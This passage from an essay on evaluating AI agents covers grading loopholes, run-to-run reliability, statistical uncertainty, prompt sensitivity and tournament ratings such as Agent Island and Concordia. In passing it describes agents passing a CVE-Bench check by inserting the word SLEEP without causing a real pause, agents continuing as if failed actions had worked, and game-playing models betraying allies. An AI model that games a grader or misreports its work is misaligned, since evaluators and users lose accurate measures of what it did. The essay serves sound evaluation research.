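Some of these faults are easy to miss because the check looks reasonable. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, includes an attack that makes a database pause. Its grading program searched the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by including the word anywhere in a request, even if the database never paused. Fixing this check removed an overestimate of 32.5 points.

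Test-makers can catch many such faults by running one agent that does nothing and another that copies out everything it can find. If either scores well, the check needs more conditions. For an impossible airline request, for example, the check could also require the agent to look up the ticket and explain the refusal.

### Success on every run

An agent that does nothing scores 38 percent on the airline tasks every time, so a repeatable score is not necessarily valid. Agents that do real work are less predictable, and a single pass rate does not show this. If an agent passes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, it passes all k runs with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and k = 8, that is about 17 percent.

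A pass rate of 80 percent over many tasks can come from an agent that has an 80 percent chance of passing each task, or from one that always passes four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Passes at least one of eight runs | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Passes all eight runs | 17% | 80% |

A company could give agent B the tasks it always passes and send the others to staff, but it would have to check all of agent A's work.

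ThinkingBox measures this difference. It has 507 tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's IT and staff support. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the records, so nothing remains from earlier attempts. A simulated user gives details such as the booking reference only when the agent asks for them. A program grades the final records, not the order of the agent's actions, so the agent can take any route to the result. Each model attempts every task 20 times.

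| Model | Passes a single run | Passes at least one of 20 | Passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 look equally good on a single run, but Kimi solved more tasks at least once, while Claude solved more tasks every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, later tested newer models and found a larger contrast. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 percent of single runs, about the same as GPT-5.4, but it passed all 20 runs on 47.5 percent of tasks, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.4. If Claude Opus 5 had had a 66.5 percent chance of passing every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on only 0.03 percent of them. It must therefore be highly reliable on some tasks and poor on others, like agent B.

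Passing at least once in 20 tries matters less for this kind of work than for mathematics, where someone can discard the wrong attempts. In a real booking system, a failed attempt may already have cancelled the wrong room. Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by main fault. On average, 10 percent ended with the agent making a wrong change to the records. In 80 percent, the agent did not recover from a tool error or a failed lookup, sometimes carrying on as if the action had worked.

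Requiring success on every run also magnifies faults in the test. If the simulated user spoiled 2 percent of runs at random, even a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs only 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). Researchers who use this measure need a very reliable simulated user, or a way to identify and exclude the runs it spoils.

### How many tasks a score needs

A pass rate is an estimate from a sample of tasks. With n tasks, one run each and a pass rate of p, its standard error is

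√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 30 tasks and a pass rate of 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 18 points, in each direction, so the agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 32 to 68 percent.

STSS has 30 tasks. Because it gives partial marks, the formula only approximates the uncertainty in its scores. GPT-3.5 with the extra planning module beat GPT-4 without it by the equivalent of one more successful task, which is far too little to show a real difference.

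Wang and colleagues did not repeat the simulations because a full evaluation of one agent cost about $300 at 2023 prices, or $10 per task. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 384 tasks, or $3,840 per agent. They also made a cheaper test from 325 conversations taken from the simulations, which cost $7.50 in total, but it can't show whether anyone turns up to the party. With the planning module, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well in the conversation test (0.762 and 0.748, with each task counting equally), but they scored 0.431 and 0.550 in the town. The gap in the town could be due to chance with only 30 tasks, so these results can't settle whether the conversation test missed a real difference between the models.

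Running the same tasks more often doesn't make a score much more precise. Claude Opus 5's score on ThinkingBox has a standard error of 1.9 points after 20 runs of each task. By the formula above, one run of each task would have given 2.1 points. The difference is small because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the test-makers happened to include. A more precise pass rate therefore requires more tasks, though extra runs do help show whether an agent is dependable.

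### Wording that changes the result

More tasks and runs reduce chance errors, but every run may share the same arbitrary design choice. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as SILICA, running each version 30 times.

The first test varied the format of the persona in the agent's prompt. Every version described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but one was a paragraph of prose, another a bulleted list and another a table of labels and values. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the prose one.

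GPT-5.2 also played against a program that always cooperated, so an agent earned 3 points in a round if it cooperated and 5 if it defected. Agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose persona. That is the largest possible difference, so in practically every round the table agents must have defected and the prose agents must have cooperated.

Changing the persona's format shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A ranking of these models by how cooperative they are could therefore depend on whether the researcher wrote the persona in bullet points. Such large effects are not universal, since SILICA's restatements of the rules had significant effects in only a minority of comparisons.

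Ye and colleagues then kept the prose persona and reworded the game's instructions. Agents cooperated more when the instructions used moral language than when they used standard game-theory language or language about risk, although the payoffs were the same. This is less clearly a fault than the effect of bullet points, because people also respond to moral language and a good simulation of people might be expected to do the same. But it does distort a test of how well an agent maximises its payoff.

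Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds made little difference. Most shifts in cooperation were below 10 percentage points, and most shifts in payoff were below 0.2 points per round. The layout of the persona mattered much more, a difference that would have been hard to predict.

The number of games grows quickly when testing every combination. Three persona formats and three sets of instructions make nine combinations, or 270 games at 30 runs each, for a single model. Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim being tested, and testing several models before making a claim about language models in general. For a benchmark, the simplest precaution is to use several equivalent prompts and report the range of scores.

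### Why published scores are hard to compare

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from quite different tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 10 points higher on SWE-bench Pro when it ran in a different scaffold. Social simulations have more parts that can change, because researchers also choose which models play the other characters, what each character knows, and how the conversation proceeds.

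*Is this the real life?* (2024) isolated one of these choices. It had GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B play out social tasks as separate agents with private information, as separate agents that could see each other's goals, or as a single model writing the whole conversation. GPT-4 judged how well the characters reached their goals. Scores were significantly higher when the agents could see each other's goals or when one model wrote both parts. A reader who saw only the scores might mistake the absence of private information for better social skills.

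A model can have more than one published score on the same benchmark. Microsoft's account of ThinkingBox gives Claude Opus 4.6 a pass rate of 37.9 percent, while Li and colleagues' paper gives it 32.1 percent. GPT-5.4 scores 65.4 percent in both. The difference for Claude is about three times the standard error reported in the paper, so some part of the test or the model's settings probably changed. The choice of figure could change whether a new model appears better or worse than Claude Opus 4.6.

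Zhu and colleagues include reporting in their checklist for agent benchmarks. They ask for open data and code, a statement of what ability the test measures, an estimate of how much known flaws affect the scores, measures of statistical uncertainty, and suitable baselines. For a simulated social environment, a complete report would need to include at least the following:

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
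|---|---|
| The tested model's version and settings, the scaffold and the full prompts | A better scaffold looks like a better model |
| The models and prompts for the other characters, and what each character knows | An easier partner looks like better social skill |
| The benchmark's version and the exact tasks | "SOTOPIA-hard" can mean 20 tasks or 70 |
| The scoring rule, including any judge model and its instructions | A more generous judge raises every score |
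| Who the human raters were and how often they agreed | A judge may match one group of people and not another |
| The number of tasks, the runs per task and the margin of error | A difference of one task looks like a finding |
| Success on a single run and on every run | An erratic agent looks as good as a dependable one |
| Scores for an agent that does nothing and for people | Nobody can tell whether 38 percent is good |
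| Results under equivalent prompts | The score may depend on the layout of a persona |

Some developers now report much of this. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that try to improve on published machine-learning results in science, and checks it against each item on Zhu and colleagues' checklist. The tested agent has no access to the final test data, and a separate agent runs the scoring code. Another agent looks for cheating, and the researchers compared its decisions with people's. They report how much results vary between runs and compare the agents with both the published methods and a simple baseline that only tunes the settings. They say the main omission is that they did not have human researchers attempt the same tasks.

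## Comparing models that are tested against one another

When a language model plays the buyer or the customer, test-makers usually try to use the same model with every agent they test. Some designers instead have the tested models play one another, so the test changes whenever a new model joins. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) gives two reasons for this design. Opponents adapt to what a player does, so there is no fixed set of tasks to leak. And because each game has one winner, it is always possible for a new model to beat the current leader, whereas a model that scores 99 percent on a fixed benchmark leaves its successors almost no room to do better.

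### How a game works

Murphy based Agent Island on *Survivor*, a television competition in which contestants vote one another out. For each game, a program randomly picks seven different models and gives them meaningless labels, such as PXBB, which hide their identities from one another.

A game has five elimination rounds. In each round, every player picks another player for a private talk. The players then take turns telling the group why they should stay, and each votes in secret to remove someone else. The player with the most votes is eliminated, and the program breaks ties at random. All players, including those already eliminated, then update their notes on the game.

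After five rounds, the two remaining players make a final pitch to a jury of the five eliminated players, which chooses the winner. A player therefore has to survive without alienating the players it removes. In one published game, a player called XTFR agreed to an alliance with ZJLW in the first private talk. When three players were left, XTFR voted against ZJLW, then told the jury that this showed it put its principles above loyalty. The jury chose the other finalist, PXBB. XTFR's vote against ZJLW can't alone explain the result, since PXBB had voted against ZJLW too.

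### How wins become skill scores

Murphy ranks the players with the Plackett-Luce model, which estimates strength from contests with any number of entrants. Each player i has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)

A player with a skill of 5.64 facing six players with a skill of 1 wins 5.64/11.64, or about 48 percent, of its games. Against six players as good as itself, it wins one game in seven, or about 14 percent.

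To estimate the skills, a program starts every model at 1 and repeats two steps 2,000 times. For each game, it draws a random number Z, whose average is 1 divided by the total skill of the seven players. It then draws a new skill for each model from a distribution with the average

(1 + games won) / (1 + sum of Z over all the model's games)

Strong opponents raise the total skill, which makes Z smaller, so a game against them adds less to the denominator. A loss to them therefore lowers a model's estimated skill less, and a win raises it more. The 1s in the formula represent a starting assumption that each model has an average skill of 1. They keep models with few games from getting extreme scores. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, lost its only game and has an estimated skill of 0.89. Murphy discards the draws from the first 500 repetitions, averages the rest, and uses their spread to get the margin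 of error.

### Results from 999 games

Murphy's results cover 999 games among 49 models. These were the top five:

| Model | Skill | 95% interval | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 1.69–3.60 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 22% |

GPT-5.5's lead is secure under this model, even though its interval overlaps with GPT-5.2's. The estimated difference in skill is 2.54, with an interval from 0.85 to 4.61, and the probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilled is 99.8 percent. The order of the next two models is much less certain. The probability that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-5.3 Codex is only about 66 percent.

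The intervals are wide partly because each game yields little information. A model that loses the final vote gets no more credit than the first model eliminated. Murphy acknowledges that giving credit for more finishing places would identify skill faster.

In both Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet lines, each newer version that Murphy tested scored higher than the older ones, which is some evidence that the scores reflect ability, although many of the intervals overlap. But a score also depends on what a model is willing to do. Murphy warned in the funding proposal for *Agent Island* that agents might choose not to manipulate others as much as they could. A model that refuses to deceive its rivals could then lose to a less capable one that is willing to. The models also receive no reward for winning, so they might behave differently when more is at stake.

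### Progress needs a fixed reference

Doubling every skill in the formula leaves every chance of winning unchanged, so a skill score only measures a model relative to the others in the pool. If every developer replaced its model with one twice as skilled, the scores could stay exactly the same and not show the improvement.

Measuring progress requires some players to stay the same. Older models can serve this purpose while they remain in the player pool, the set of models that play one another. Murphy removed some models because they kept losing, cost too much or had unreliable providers, though their past games still count. Developers can also discontinue old models. A model with downloadable weights is a safer reference, because test-makers can keep an unchanged copy.

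He and colleagues used a player that makes random legal moves as the reference for their 22 social games. They warn that this does not make the ratings absolute, because the random player's results depend on who else is playing. They also had pairs of models meet about equally often and gave every model every role, so that no model would be favoured by easier opponents or roles.

The results show that a model's overall rating can hide large differences between roles and between games. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64 percent. In Resistance, a game about finding hidden saboteurs, GPT-5-mini was rated 1296 when looking for saboteurs and 1076 when playing as a saboteur. Qwen3-1.7B ranked last of the ten models overall but first in three of the games. A model's rank can therefore depend on which games the designers include,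 even when the pool of models stays the same.

A relative score can also stop separating the best models. Agent Island always leaves room for a better player, but developers may not be able to build one. Murphy acknowledges that if new models stop improving at the game, the leaders will trade wins without any of them pulling ahead. This would be like saturation on a fixed benchmark, except that the leading models would each win perhaps a seventh of their games instead of scoring near 100 percent.

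### Votes for models from the same provider

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that each player has a single skill level that doesn't depend on who else is in the game. Murphy tested this assumption using final votes in games where the finalists came from different providers. After accounting for how popular each provider's finalists were overall, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to support a finalist from their own provider (95 percent interval 4.7 to 11.8).

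The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's. Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero, and the Google and xAI estimates are too uncertain to establish a preference. Since the labels hid the players' identities, voters may have recognised a familiar style or found arguments like their own more convincing.

A preference of this size can change who wins. If each of the five jurors is equally likely to vote for either finalist, each finalist has a 50 percent chance of winning. If two of the jurors come from the first finalist's provider and are 15.7 percentage points more likely to vote for it, its chance of winning rises to about 62 percent, even though its skill is the same.

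OpenAI supplied 11 of the 49 models, including the top four, so its finalists may often have had jurors biased toward them. This bias can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.2, since both would have benefited. It matters more for comparisons between providers, such as GPT-5.4's narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.7. Murphy concludes that the identity of the opponents could affect a model's skill score, and that the scoring method does not account for this. Excluding jurors from the finalists' providers would be one remedy, but a similar bias might also affect the earlier elimination votes, which the analysis does not cover.

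### When three players beat one another in a circle

A single skill score also fails when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If each favorite wins 70 percent of the time, all three players win half their games overall. A rating system therefore gives them equal scores and predicts a 50 percent chance of winning for each player in every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that Elo has no predictive power in games of this kind, such as rock-paper-scissors.

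Cycles also make the ranking depend on who enters. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of C to the pool, and the two copies each win half their games against each other. If every pair plays equally often, the average win rates become:

| Player | Pool of A, B and C | Pool with a second C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43% |
| B | 50% | 57% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

B now leads and A is last, although no player has become better or worse. A developer could unintentionally change the rankings in the same way by entering several similar versions of its model.

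*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes a method called Nash averaging to deal with such copies. It finds a mixture of players that no single player can beat on average, then scores everyone against that mixture. In the example, the mixture is one-third A, one-third B and one-third C. When the second C enters, the two copies split C's third between them, so A, B and C remain tied. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that when researchers apply the method to tasks as well as players, it may base the scores on only a few tasks and ignore most of the results.

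It is unclear how often cycles occur among language models, but *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) measured them among 50 programs trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens. Among the top 20, 15 percent of all possible trios formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Some of these cycles may be due to luck, because coin flips would produce them in 25 percent of trios. Better evidence of cycles is that in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated program won clearly more than half of its games against the higher-rated one. Luck alone should produce no more than about five such cases.

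The winner also depended on how Ananda Kumar ranked the programs. One program had the best rating because it beat weak opponents by wide margins, but it was eighth by the number of opponents it beat.

Success within the pool did not carry over to outside opponents either. The 20 programs also played two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The three that beat the language models most often had ranked 16th, 17th and 20th in games against the other programs, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 across all 20. Every program won between 82.5 and 92.8 percent of its games against the language models, so small differences in that ranking mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is too large to be chance. The three programs that did best against the language models had spent more of their training on fixed outside opponents and less on earlier versions of themselves,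 which may have prepared them better for unfamiliar play.

### The Concordia contest

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive tasks, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller may both want a deal but at different prices. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Teams submitted only a scaffold, and every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. This kept teams from winning by using a better model, but it also means that the contest compared only scaffolds.

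In the five kinds of task, friends had to agree on a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and game-show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A language model served as game master and determined the results of the characters' actions.

Teams first practised on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents on new scenarios with characters the teams had not met. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent joined a group in which most characters followed a strategy written by the organisers, which tested whether it could adapt to the group's habits. In "resident" scenarios, most characters were copies of the tested agent, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when others might not.

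Some teams designed their agents around this format. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found likely collaborators. Both did poorly, ranking 20th and 23rd of 26 in the Elo ratings.

Smith and colleagues used Elo because raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable. The top five agents then played one another, along with a standard "rational agent" that served as a baseline:

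| Agent | Elo with the organisers' characters | Rank of 26 | Elo in the final | Rank of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |

The ratings in the final average 1500 because Smith and colleagues recalculated them for those six agents, so only the gaps and the order can be compared with the first stage. In the first stage, in2ai_megamind led taehun_cgcal by 24 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53 percent. In the final, taehun_cgcal led by 128 points, which corresponds to 68 percent. The first gap was small enough to be luck, but the second is less likely to be.

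The two agents' strategies may help explain the reversal. in2ai_megamind chose from several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, which may have worked better against the organisers' characters than against other strong entries. taehun_cgcal looked for common ground while tracking its own profit.

Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents using voting rules, which treat each scenario as a voter. taehun_cgcal won the final under all three rules they tried, so its win does not depend on Elo. However, in2ai_megamind came last under Elo but fourth under the voting rules. Before the final, taehun_cgcal had ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth, depending on the method.

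### Where the agents fell short

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in a scenario, to 1, the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the rational-agent baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents outperformed the baseline mainly at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

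These figures show which scenarios were hard, but not that agents lost an ability when they moved to a new one. The evidence for such a loss comes from several participants, who said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have overfitted to the practice scenarios. But the new scenarios may also have been harder, and participants complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest. The small language model also sometimes produced irrelevant text, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would cooperate.

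### Winning is not the same as cooperating

In Agent Island, a model can win only if six others lose, so the average win rate is always one in seven. In Concordia, every player can gain from a good agreement, so the average score can rise if agents become better at cooperating. Converting those scores to Elo hides this improvement, because the average rating stays the same even if every agent improves.

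The bicycle sale shows how the two aims can conflict. Suppose the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $90. One seller insists on $87, which gives it $27 of the $30 gain, but half its buyers walk away. Another always agrees on $75, which gives each side $15. If a tournament awards a win to whoever gains more from a completed sale, the first seller wins every sale it completes and the second ties every time. But the first seller averages $13.50 per attempt, compared with $15 for the second, and its buyers average $1.50.

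He and colleagues found a similar conflict in Sheriff of Nottingham, a game in which merchants try to get bags past a sheriff. The sheriff earned an average of 3.96 gold from accepting a bribe and 3.16 from inspecting a bag. But players are ranked by gold, and a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often accepted the bribe. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84 percent of the bags that came with a bribe and ranked first.

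The same thing happened when two players had to divide a set of tokens. GPT-5-mini accepted 81 percent of offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o rejected 78 percent of them. Accepting a small share is sensible if the goal is to get as many tokens as possible, but it leaves the other player ahead. These rankings therefore penalise some choices that would be reasonable in an ordinary negotiation.

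A cooperation score has the opposite weakness, because an agent that agrees to everything may do well if all its partners are cooperative. Smith and colleagues therefore included some uncooperative groups in the new scenarios to test whether agents could recognise when cooperation would not benefit them.
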